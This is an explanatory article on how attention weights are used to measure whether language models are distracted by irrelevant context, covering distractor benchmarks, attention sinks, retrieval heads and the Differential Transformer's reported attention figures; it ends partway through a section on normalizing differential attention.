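# Attention noise and answer attention: can attention weights show that a language model is distracted?

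## What is attention, and when is a language model distracted?

Nearly all language models today are transformers, neural networks in which each word of a text can draw information from the words before it. Numbers called attention weights determine how much it draws from each. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one word leaves less for the others. Researchers use these weights to measure two quantities as a model processes a prompt. Answer attention is the total weight on the words that state the answer or the evidence for it, and attention noise is the total weight on context irrelevant to the question.

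Researchers are interested in these quantities because some models get a maths problem wrong when an irrelevant sentence is added to it. They disagree about whether attention weights show what went wrong. To follow that disagreement, readers need to know what an attention weight does and what "distracted" can mean for a program.

### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and current language models keep its attention mechanism. A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (6 in the original design, 96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda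 and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream.

A head computes three vectors from each token, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label to match against the request, and the value is the content that the head passes on if the match is good. For a token at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$:

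$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the match between query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ so that long vectors do not produce extreme scores. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are all positive and sum to 1. The output $o_i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sums stop at $i$ because a language model cannot use later tokens.

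A head at the last token of a prompt might have only four tokens to attend to, "Berlin", "capital", "computers" and "is", with scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.8, so the weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If only the score of "computers" changes, from 0 to 3, the exponentials add up to 43.9 and the weight on "Berlin" drops to 0.46, even though its score is still 3.

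The effect of this shift in weights on the output depends on the values. If each value were a single number measuring how strongly it pushes towards answering "Berlin", with 5 for the token "Berlin" and 0 for the others, the output would fall from about 4 to 2.3. If the value for "Berlin" were 0.1 instead, the same shift would change almost nothing. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out more generally that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. The extreme case is an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention but contributes little content.

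After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because each component adds its output to the token's vector, Ferrando and colleagues can split any logit into a sum with one term for each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads. The attention weights in a single head therefore directly affect only one term of a long sum, though they can affect other terms indirectly, because later layers use the head's output.

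### What counts as distraction

A model is distracted by added text when the text doesn't change the correct answer but lowers the model's accuracy or the probability it gives to that answer. The definition has to leave out attention, because if distraction meant high attention noise, nobody could test whether attention noise reveals it.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measures the loss on a single prompt as $\Delta = \log(p_{\text{short}}/p_c)$, where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability of the right answer given only the evidence and the question, and $p_c$ is its probability after the extra text is added. A loss of 0.69 means that the probability has halved.

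The probability of "Berlin" can fall because its own logit drops or because another word's logit rises. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by tracking the logit of the right answer. They illustrate the effect by putting different sentences in front of one prompt, "The capital of Germany is".

| Sentence placed before the prompt | Kind of text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
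|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | helpful context | +4.8 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | rival statement | −2.6 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | confusable distractor | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | neutral filler | −1.1 |

In the table, helpful context states the answer, and a distractor is any text that does not. Neutral filler is a distractor that resembles neither the question nor the evidence. A confusable distractor has the same form as the evidence. A rival statement is a confusable distractor that gives a different answer to the same question. A change of −1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" cuts its odds by a factor of three against any word whose logit is unchanged. A longer sentence about computers and simulations lowered the logit by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement about Munich did.

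The sentence about France looks like evidence and does not contain the answer, yet it helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports the same effect for the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue with "love" or "football". Adding a sentence before it saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian made "Spanish" the top prediction, presumably because it showed what kind of word should come next. So the form of a text does not determine whether it distracts. In these examples the model has already learned the fact and needs only a hint about the task. When the answer appears only in the prompt, as with a made-up secret code, a statement of the same form gives the model a wrong code to copy.

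The definition is also hard to apply to some rival statements. If a prompt names another city as the capital of Germany, the right answer is still Berlin. But in Liu's test, the prompt gives the secret code of the river as 4821, a rival statement gives the same river another code, and nothing in the text shows which is true. Answering with the rival code is scored as wrong, but it is hard to call that a plain mistake. Losses from such rivals measure the effect of contradiction at least as much as that of distraction.

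### How strong the effect is

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the standard early demonstration, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 grade-school maths problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age now (24). They added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. By varying the added sentence's topic, names and numbers, they produced 58,052 variants and tested models on 4,000 of them.

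With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example leads the model to write out its steps, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved every variant of only 6 of the 100 problems, though this is a strict standard because each problem had about forty variants. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was off topic (80.7%).

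One weakness of the design is that the model already solved nearly all of the original problems, so a changed answer would almost always be a wrong one. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect fragility under any edit. That fragility cannot explain the gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences, because both groups contain an edit. Sampling also showed that the model could still solve almost all of the problems, since at least one of 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of them.

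In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, to get finer control over the amount of irrelevant text. Each problem starts as a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each edge shows how one quantity depends on another. One path through the graph leads to the answer. They add nodes off that path as distractors, turn the whole graph into sentences, and shuffle the sentences. The distractors therefore have the same form as the evidence but cannot change the solution.

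They gave six models problems with 2 to 5 reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, 100 problems per condition. At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. These are all-or-nothing scores, which count a solution only if every equation in it is correct. Final answers held up much better, so GPT-4.1 was not getting 98% of the answers wrong. (All the arithmetic is modulo 5, which means that even a blind guess is right one time in five.)

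Yang and colleagues also fit a power law in which error grows with the number of distractors $m$ as $m^{\delta}$. Grok's exponent rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step problems. The second exponent seems inconsistent with the scores above. If error means the share of solutions that fail, it rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. The finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems seems more reliable than the formula.

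Training with distractors helps a good deal. The same team trained one copy of a small Llama model on problems with many distractors and another on clean problems. On problems of familiar length with many distractors, the first copy scored 78% and the second 36%, and the first did no worse on clean problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the developers' report on a much larger model, describes a similar result for factual questions. Irrelevant documents cut scores by 30–40%, and training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

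Newer models differ widely in how much irrelevant text affects them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 100 grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences added. Only gpt-4o-mini's performance collapsed, while that of o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash barely changed. In *DERELAB* (2026), where new facts arrive turn by turn, irrelevant updates wrongly changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers to easy items 36.2% of the time and GPT-5.1's 0.9% of the time. Harder distractors still lower the scores of reasoning models. These models lost 14 to 20 points on the maths problems in *DAGGER* (2026), and *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports average losses from about 9% to 80% across seven reasoning models.

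Average accuracy can also hide the effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers per question with and without them. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But on the science benchmark GPQA, its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 12 points, after a correction for chance, while other questions became easier. Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy on GPQA fell by 3 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53. Whether a question became harder for one model hardly predicted whether it became harder for another. Neither a single wrong answer after text is added nor an unchanged average is therefore strong evidence of whether a model is distracted, and finding out takes repeated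 runs on the same question.

### The intuition about attention

The idea that attention weights could show what happens in these cases dates from the paper that introduced the transformer, where Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, go further and call each weight "a direct indication of how important" an input is relative to the others.

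If that is right, a distracted model should attend to the wrong words. Text that lowers the probability of the right answer should also draw attention weight away from the evidence, and among prompts of the same length, the model should fail most often on those where the evidence receives the least weight. One GSM-IC example gives some reason for doubt. A bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is what a year's supply costs (the answer is $48). After a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. That calculation leaves out the two months that a bar lasts and doesn't use the irrelevant number at all.

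## How are answer attention and attention noise measured?

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and on a 4,000-token prompt they produce about eight billion attention weights. Answer attention and attention noise each summarize these weights in a single number. *Differential Transformer* (2024), which introduced the term "attention noise", reports both numbers for answers at different depths of a prompt. Researchers have no agreed way of computing them, and the choice of method can make the same model look focused or distracted.

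### The basic recipe

The researcher first marks which tokens of the prompt state the answer and which are irrelevant. This is easiest in a prompt built for the purpose, such as unrelated text with one sentence about a secret code hidden in it. The researcher has to mark tokens by position rather than by string, because a code such as 4821 may also appear in an irrelevant passage. The question, the instructions and any formatting tokens belong to neither group. It is safer to count rival statements separately, because they bear on the question and attention to them isn't noise by the usual definition. A model that copies the code from a rival statement could therefore show very little attention noise.

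The next choice is the token whose attention to read. This is often the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its reply from there. The researcher then picks some layers and heads and adds up the weights. If $A$ is the set of answer positions, $R$ the set of irrelevant positions and $i$ the position of the reading token, then for head $h$:

$$a^*_h = \sum_{j \in A} a^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad n_h = \sum_{j \in R} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

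The answer attention $a^*$ is $a^*_h$ averaged over the chosen heads and then over prompts, and the attention noise $n$ is $n_h$ averaged in the same way.

Two further measures combine these numbers with each other or with the length of the prompt. One is the ratio $n/a^*$, or equivalently the answer's share $a^*/(a^*+n)$. The other is the weight per answer token relative to the average token in the context:

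$$r = \frac{a^*/|A|}{1/N}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of answer tokens and $N$ the number of tokens in the prompt. The weights sum to 1, so the average token gets a weight of $1/N$. If $r = 1$, the answer tokens get no more weight than average.

When noise is divided by answer attention, the result depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after the division. Suppose one head has answer attention 0.5 and noise 0.1, and another has answer attention 0.01 and noise 0.6. Dividing the average noise by the average answer attention gives about 1.4. Computing the ratio in each head and then averaging gives about 30, almost all of it from the second head.

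### A worked example

Suppose a 4,000-token prompt contains one attention sink with a weight of 0.40, ten answer tokens with a total weight of 0.05, 39 question tokens with a total of 0.20, and 3,950 irrelevant tokens with a total of 0.35.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer attention | – | 0.05 | The answer gets little attention |
| Noise divided by answer attention | 0.35 / 0.05 | 7 | Irrelevant text dominates |
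| Answer's share of the two | 0.05 / 0.40 | 1/8 | Irrelevant text dominates |
| Answer token against average token | 0.005 / 0.00025 | 20 | The answer stands out |
| Answer token against irrelevant token | 0.005 / 0.0000886 | 56 | The answer stands out strongly |

All five figures are correct, but the attention weights alone can't show which verdict is right, because the effect of the irrelevant text also depends on how its value vectors combine. If all 3,950 vectors point in the same direction, they add up and outweigh the answer seven to one. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the size of their weighted sum grows with the square root of their number. For vectors of length 1, that sum is about $0.0000886 \times \sqrt{3950} \approx 0.0056$. Ten answer tokens whose value vectors point in the same direction would contribute 0.05, about nine times as much.

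The per-token figures also don't show how unevenly the noise may be spread. If a single ten-token distractor held 0.30 of the 0.35, it would have six times the weight of the answer, yet the average irrelevant token would still get only 1/56 as much weight as an answer token. So when a prompt contains distractors that could be mistaken for the answer, the weight on each one is more informative than an average over all the irrelevant text.

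### What to do with attention sinks

In the example, the sink gets the largest weight. This is realistic, and real sinks can be even larger. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token takes almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 405B. The paper also reports that 80% of the model's heads form strong sinks, but this is a weaker finding, because a head counts as a strong sink if it gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. By that test, 80% of heads could qualify even if the first token received only 24% of all attention.

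That test comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). On 64-token passages, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL passed it. On passages of random tokens, 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B still passed, so the sink hardly depends on the content of the text.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head that responds to one particular pattern must put its weight somewhere even when that pattern is absent. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to a special token at the start of the text. The start token has the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and effectively switches the head off.

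Experiments with other kinds of attention support this explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, and found no sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a learned gate that can scale down a head's output. The first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. A large weight on the sink is therefore poor evidence of distraction, and if a comparison of two architectures ignores sinks, it may mostly reflect differences in how their heads reduce their output.

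Sinks are not always at the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, also list delimiters and words with little meaning. They describe a rule that classes token $j$ as a sink if the attention it receives from all tokens is more than $\tau$ times the average for a token:

$$\sum_{i} a_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} a_{ik}$$

One study they cite sets $\tau$ at 1,000. The average on the right is always 1, because each of the $N$ tokens gives out a total weight of 1. A sink in a 4,000-token prompt must therefore receive an average weight of more than 0.25. No token can qualify in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so the threshold has to fit the prompt's length. Su and colleagues also require that the token carry little information, since a high weight alone could mean that the token is important.

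Sinks can still affect a model's output, though. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output. A sink with a small value vector may matter too. In models that handle several media, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats the sink's value as a shared bias added to every token's output, and performance improved when the researchers turned head outputs towards it. But because this bias is the same for every token, it contains no information about which code belongs to the river.

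Leaving the sink out of both groups, as in the table, gives an answer attention of 0.05 and a noise of 0.35. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises these to 0.08 and 0.58, but the ratio of noise to answer attention stays at 7. Counting the sink as noise gives a noise of 0.75 and a ratio of 15. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition similar to this last one, in which attention noise is weight on special tokens and punctuation. A model with less noise by that definition may give just as much attention to irrelevant sentences.

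The way they compare kinds of token is another reason to check how a number was calculated. For each head, they add up the weights in each of four categories, average over tokens and 1,600 samples, then apply a softmax to the four averages so that they sum to 1. If they apply the softmax to the raw averages, the differences between categories shrink. The four values in the worked example would go from 0.40, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 to 0.29, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27, and the answer would seem to get nearly as much attention as the irrelevant text.

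In some models, the sink is an extra score in the softmax rather than a token. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), each head in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models has a learned score of this kind, called a sink logit, which absorbs weight. The weights on the real tokens therefore sum to less than 1, and a researcher who compares GPT-OSS with other models has to treat the missing weight the same way as the weight on the other models' first-token sinks.

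### All heads or only retrieval heads

Most attention heads do something other than find the answer. If 50 of 1,000 heads give the answer a weight of 0.5 and the rest give it 0.001, the average over all heads is 0.026. Even if those 50 heads stopped giving the answer any weight, the average would fall by only 0.025, and small increases in the other heads' weights could hide the drop. Many researchers therefore measure only retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage and copy from it.

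Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, gave the standard method for finding them. They hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its reply, they check each head's largest attention weight. If it falls on a needle token identical to the one that the model is producing, they count that token as copied by the head. The retrieval score is

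$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied and $k$ the needle. They average the score over about 600 tests, made up of three needles with their texts, 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions. A head with an average score above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

In the models Wu and colleagues tested, only 3% to 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. When they disabled the top 20 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, its accuracy at finding the needle was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they disabled 20 random heads. Fine-tuned models largely kept the retrieval heads of their base models, but the heads differed between model families, so researchers have to find them again for each family. Some retrieval heads were active only for certain texts, so a list made from one kind of prompt may miss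 heads that work on another.

The head in the worked example would score zero on this test, however well it picked out the answer, because its largest weight is on the sink.

Removing the sink can also hide a retrieval head's failure. Wu and colleagues found that when the model missed the needle and made something up, these heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the prompt. Suppose a failing head gives 0.95 to the sink, 0.03 to the answer and 0.02 to irrelevant text. If we remove the sink and rescale the other weights, the head's answer attention rises to 0.60, so it appears to be working. The answer's share $a^*/(a^*+n)$ is also 0.60, because it ignores the sink too. For retrieval heads it is better to report the raw weights, including the one on the sink.

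Other selection methods give different lists of heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, choose heads by how much attention links the question to the relevant text in a few realistic tasks. Liu uses the eight heads that attend most to the evidence when the prompt contains nothing else. Choosing heads by their attention in one version of a prompt selects some of them partly because of that version's wording, so their attention will tend to be lower in any other version, whether or not the added text distracts the model.

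Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, object that all such methods look only at where a head reads. They score what it writes:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,\left(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

The matrix $W_O$ turns the value $v_j$ into what the head adds to the residual stream, and multiplying that by $u_y$ gives its effect on the logit of the right answer. In the paper's illustration, one head gives a phrase a weight of 0.30 and adds nothing to the answer's logit, while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length.

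They tested the method on questions whose answers the model must infer from the needle's meaning. Disabling the method's top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' score cut it only to 0.292. Disabling the heads picked by a version of the new method that used only attention weights cut it to 0.148, about halfway between those two results. On Gemma-3-27B, this version did more damage than the full method. So attention weights can be used to find many of the important heads, but less reliably across models.

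The choice of layers raises similar problems. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the first token gets little attention in the first layers and suddenly much more around layer 2. Averages that include the first layers therefore mix heads with and without a sink. The heads that Gema and colleagues found were mostly in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, but more spread out in two other models. A fixed rule such as "read the last quarter of the layers" could work for one model and miss the relevant heads in another.

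### Which tokens to read from and which to mark

Measuring attention only from the last prompt token misses any copying that happens later in the response. If the tokenizer splits 4821 into digits, the model predicts only the "4" at the last prompt token, and a copying head attends to the "8" at the next step. If the model starts its reply with "The code of the river is", or reasons for several hundred tokens first, the copying happens much later.

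Averaging over every generated token dilutes the steps when the model attends to the evidence. A head that gives the evidence 0.5 of its attention during 4 of 40 tokens and none otherwise averages 0.05. Gema and colleagues use only the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token. This is sensible for finding heads, but it can't be used to compare successes with failures, because a model that gives a completely wrong answer has no such steps. For that comparison, a researcher can feed the model the correct answer token by token and measure the attention at each step, regardless of what the model would have written by itself.

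The results also depend on the size of the marked span. Suppose the ten answer tokens in the worked example are part of a 30-token sentence, and the other 20 tokens receive 0.04 of the 0.35 counted as noise. Marking the whole sentence raises answer attention from 0.05 to 0.09 and lowers the ratio of noise to answer attention from 7 to 3.4, but the mean weight per marked token falls from 0.005 to 0.003. The same attention weights therefore make the model look more focused when summed over the span and less focused when averaged.

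Marking the whole sentence is usually better when the answer takes some inference. In one of Gema and colleagues' examples, a head attends to the words "Eiffel Tower" and outputs "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Marking only the name would count this useful attention as noise.

Even the attention on the question tokens is hard to classify, because later tokens have already absorbed information from earlier ones by the end of the prompt. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* that erasing a word's stored keys and values doesn't remove the information that has already passed to later tokens. Some of the 0.20 on the question in the worked example may therefore carry the answer, or the content of a distractor, that the question tokens absorbed from earlier text.

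### Attention entropy

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and it needs no marks on the prompt:

$$E = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

The entropy $E$ is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\log N$ when all $N$ tokens get the same weight. With natural logarithms, $e^E$ is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. In the worked example, if the weights are even within each group, that number is about 140. It rises to about 1,250 without the sink, so that single token accounts for most of the apparent concentration.

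Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a head is attending to the answer. Kobyzev and colleagues found the lowest entropy in the ordinary transformer, which also put the most weight on special tokens and punctuation. In the worked example, swapping the weights of the answer tokens with those of ten irrelevant tokens would not change the entropy.

Kobyzev and colleagues' comparison with the other models in their study has another problem. Differential attention subtracts one attention map from another, which can produce negative weights, and the entropy formula doesn't work with negative weights. The researchers therefore subtract the lowest weight from every weight and divide by the total. If the lowest weight is −0.01 in a 1,000-token text, this adds 0.01 to every token's weight, or 10 in total, to weights that originally summed to 1 at most. The result is close to uniform whatever the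 model did, so the high entropy they report for differential attention may partly come from the correction.

Entropy is more useful for finding heads that respond to a change in the text. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a small Dutch model stories in which Megan "again" eats an apple after eating only a pear. Some versions also mention an apple that she did not eat, and others mention only pears. The team measured each head's entropy at the word "again", excluding the word's attention to itself, and disabled the 25 heads whose entropy differed most between the two versions. This changed how strongly the model predicted "apple" when the story had mentioned one, but not when it had mentioned only pears. They warn that widely spread attention need not mean confusion, because a model may need information from many places.

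### Practical limits

All of these measures require access to the model's internals. Companies that offer closed models such as GPT-5.5 don't release attention weights, so outside researchers can compute answer attention only for models they can run themselves.

The fast software that runs most models doesn't return the attention weights. FlashAttention, the best-known example, saves memory by processing the attention matrix in small blocks and never storing all of it. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the full matrix has $N^2$ entries per head. At two bytes per entry, storing the matrices for all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B would take about 33 GB for a 4,000-token prompt and about 20 TB for 100,000 tokens.

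Reading attention from only one token avoids most of this memory use, because it needs only one row of each matrix, or about 200 MB in all at 100,000 tokens. The notes to Wu and colleagues' code, on Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* page, describe doing this by processing the prompt with FlashAttention, storing the keys and values, and then switching to ordinary attention. The stored keys and values still take up more than 50 GB for 100,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, but this grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

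When a model returns output probabilities but no attention weights, researchers can measure a word's influence by deleting it. Jiang and colleagues remove one word at a time and compare the model's predictions. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, below the 12.1% for "significant". This method needs a separate run for every word, and each deletion shifts the positions of the words after it. It measures how much a word affects the output, which may differ from how much attention the word receives.

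## How much attention do models give to the answer?

In *Differential Transformer*, researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research measured how an ordinary transformer divides its attention when the answer is hidden in a long text. The answer got 3% to 9% of the attention, and irrelevant context got about half. They argued that attention to irrelevant context drowns out the answer, and they built a model meant to cancel it. The new model gave the answer 27% to 40% and irrelevant context 1% or 2%, and it found the answer much more often. However, the two models' attention figures may not be on the same scale.

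### The test and the models

The researchers hid short sentences in a long text, each giving a "magic number" for one city, and asked for the numbers of one or two cities. They put the sentence with the answer at one of five depths, from 0% (the start of the text) to 100% (the end), and scattered the other city sentences at random. They ran 50 samples for each combination of depth and text length. The sentences about other cities can be confused with the answer, but they don't contradict it.

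Both models have about 2.8 billion parameters and 28 layers. The ordinary model has 24 heads per layer, while the differential model has 12 because each of its heads computes two sets of attention weights. The researchers trained both from scratch with the same recipe, using 350 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens. They then trained them on a further 1.5 billion tokens to handle prompts of up to 64,000 tokens.

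### How differential attention works

A differential head has two sets of queries and keys and one set of values. It computes two attention maps (complete tables of attention weights) and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

$$\text{DiffAttn}(X) = \left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

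Here $X$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, $Q_1$ and $K_1$ the first set of queries and keys, $Q_2$ and $K_2$ the second set, and $V$ the values. If both maps give an irrelevant token a similar weight, the subtraction removes most of that weight. The researchers compare this to noise-cancelling headphones. The model learns both maps and $\lambda$ from ordinary next-token prediction, without labels showing which tokens are noise.

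Suppose the first map puts a weight of 0.30 on the answer and 0.70 on the rest of the text, the second puts 0.05 and 0.95 on them, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the second map from the first leaves $0.30 - 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.265$ on the answer and $0.70 - 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.035$ on the rest. The answer's weight has fallen slightly, but it is now more than seven times the weight on everything else.

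The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the second map to subtract. All heads in a layer share it, and it starts training at

$$\lambda_{\text{init}} = 0.8 - 0.6\,e^{-0.3(l-1)}$$

in layer $l$, which is 0.2 in the first layer and almost 0.8 in the last. After the subtraction, the model rescales each head's output vector to a standard size. This step turns out to be essential. In tests with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the differential model had a lower prediction loss than the ordinary one (3.062 against 3.087), but without the rescaling its loss rose to 3.122. Adding the rescaling to an ordinary model with half as many, wider heads made almost no difference (3.086), so the benefit doesn't come from the rescaling alone.

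### Attention and accuracy

The table shows each model's attention figures and accuracy. The accuracy columns give averages over eight prompt lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with eight city sentences and one question.

| Depth of the answer | Ordinary: answer attention | Ordinary: attention noise | Ordinary: accuracy | Differential: answer attention | Differential: attention noise | Differential: accuracy |
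|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

On average, irrelevant context received ten times as much attention as the answer in the ordinary model and a twentieth as much in the differential model.

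The researchers also tested prompts of about 4,000 tokens. With a single city sentence, both models always found the number. With two questions per prompt, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 0.85 with two city sentences to 0.62 with four and 0.55 with six. The differential model scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.85. Prompt length and the number of questions were the same in these three conditions, so the ordinary model probably declined because the added city sentences were easy to confuse with the answers.

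At 64,000 tokens, the ordinary model averaged 0.52 over the five depths and the differential model 0.86. With the answer at 25% depth, the scores were 0.12 and 0.88. The differential model's lead was largest at this length. At 56,000 tokens the averages were 0.78 and 0.84, and over all eight lengths they were 0.72 and 0.89. The ordinary model did better in a few conditions. With the answer at the start of a 32,000-token prompt, it scored 0.88 and the differential model 0.44.

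The ordinary model's accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length either. It drops to 0.50 at 40,000 tokens and recovers to 0.78 at 56,000. Each figure is an average over 250 samples, too many for chance to explain a swing that large. Something other than length must also affect accuracy, perhaps the choice of texts or the positions of the other city sentences.

### Low answer attention without failure

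The ordinary model never failed on prompts with one city sentence, which suggests that answer attention of a few percent is enough. But *Differential Transformer* doesn't state how many city sentences were in the prompts used for the attention table, so the model may have given the answer more attention in the one-sentence prompts than the table shows.

The comparison by depth supports the same conclusion. With the answer at the end of the text, the ordinary model gave it 0.09 and found it every time, at every length. With the answer at 25% depth, the differential model gave it 0.30 and found it 77% of the time. So if the attention figures hold at these lengths, the differential model sometimes missed an answer that got more attention than the ordinary model gave to one it always found.

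In the ordinary model, attention and accuracy rise together over the second half of the text. This fits the idea that attention matters, but an answer at the end is also right next to the question, which could raise both independently. In the first half, attention to the answer was 0.03 at all three depths, while accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy varied much more, with values of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.70. The rounded 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, but a difference that small seems unlikely to explain such a gap in accuracy.

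### Are the two models' figures comparable?

In a differential head, the attention weights from each token sum to $1 - \lambda$ instead of 1, because the first map contributes 1 and the second subtracts $\lambda$. At the starting values of $\lambda$, that sum is 0.8 in the first layer and about 0.2 in the last. Some weights can also be negative, which makes the choice of normalization formula matter a great deal. The researchers describe the scores in their table as "normalized" without giving the formula.

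A differential head with $\lambda = 0.8$ could give 0.10 to the answer, 0.09 to the question, a total of 0.15 to some irrelevant tokens, and a total of −0.14 to the others. These weights sum to 0.20.

| Normalization | Answer attention | Attention noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Divide by the sum of the weights (0.20) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
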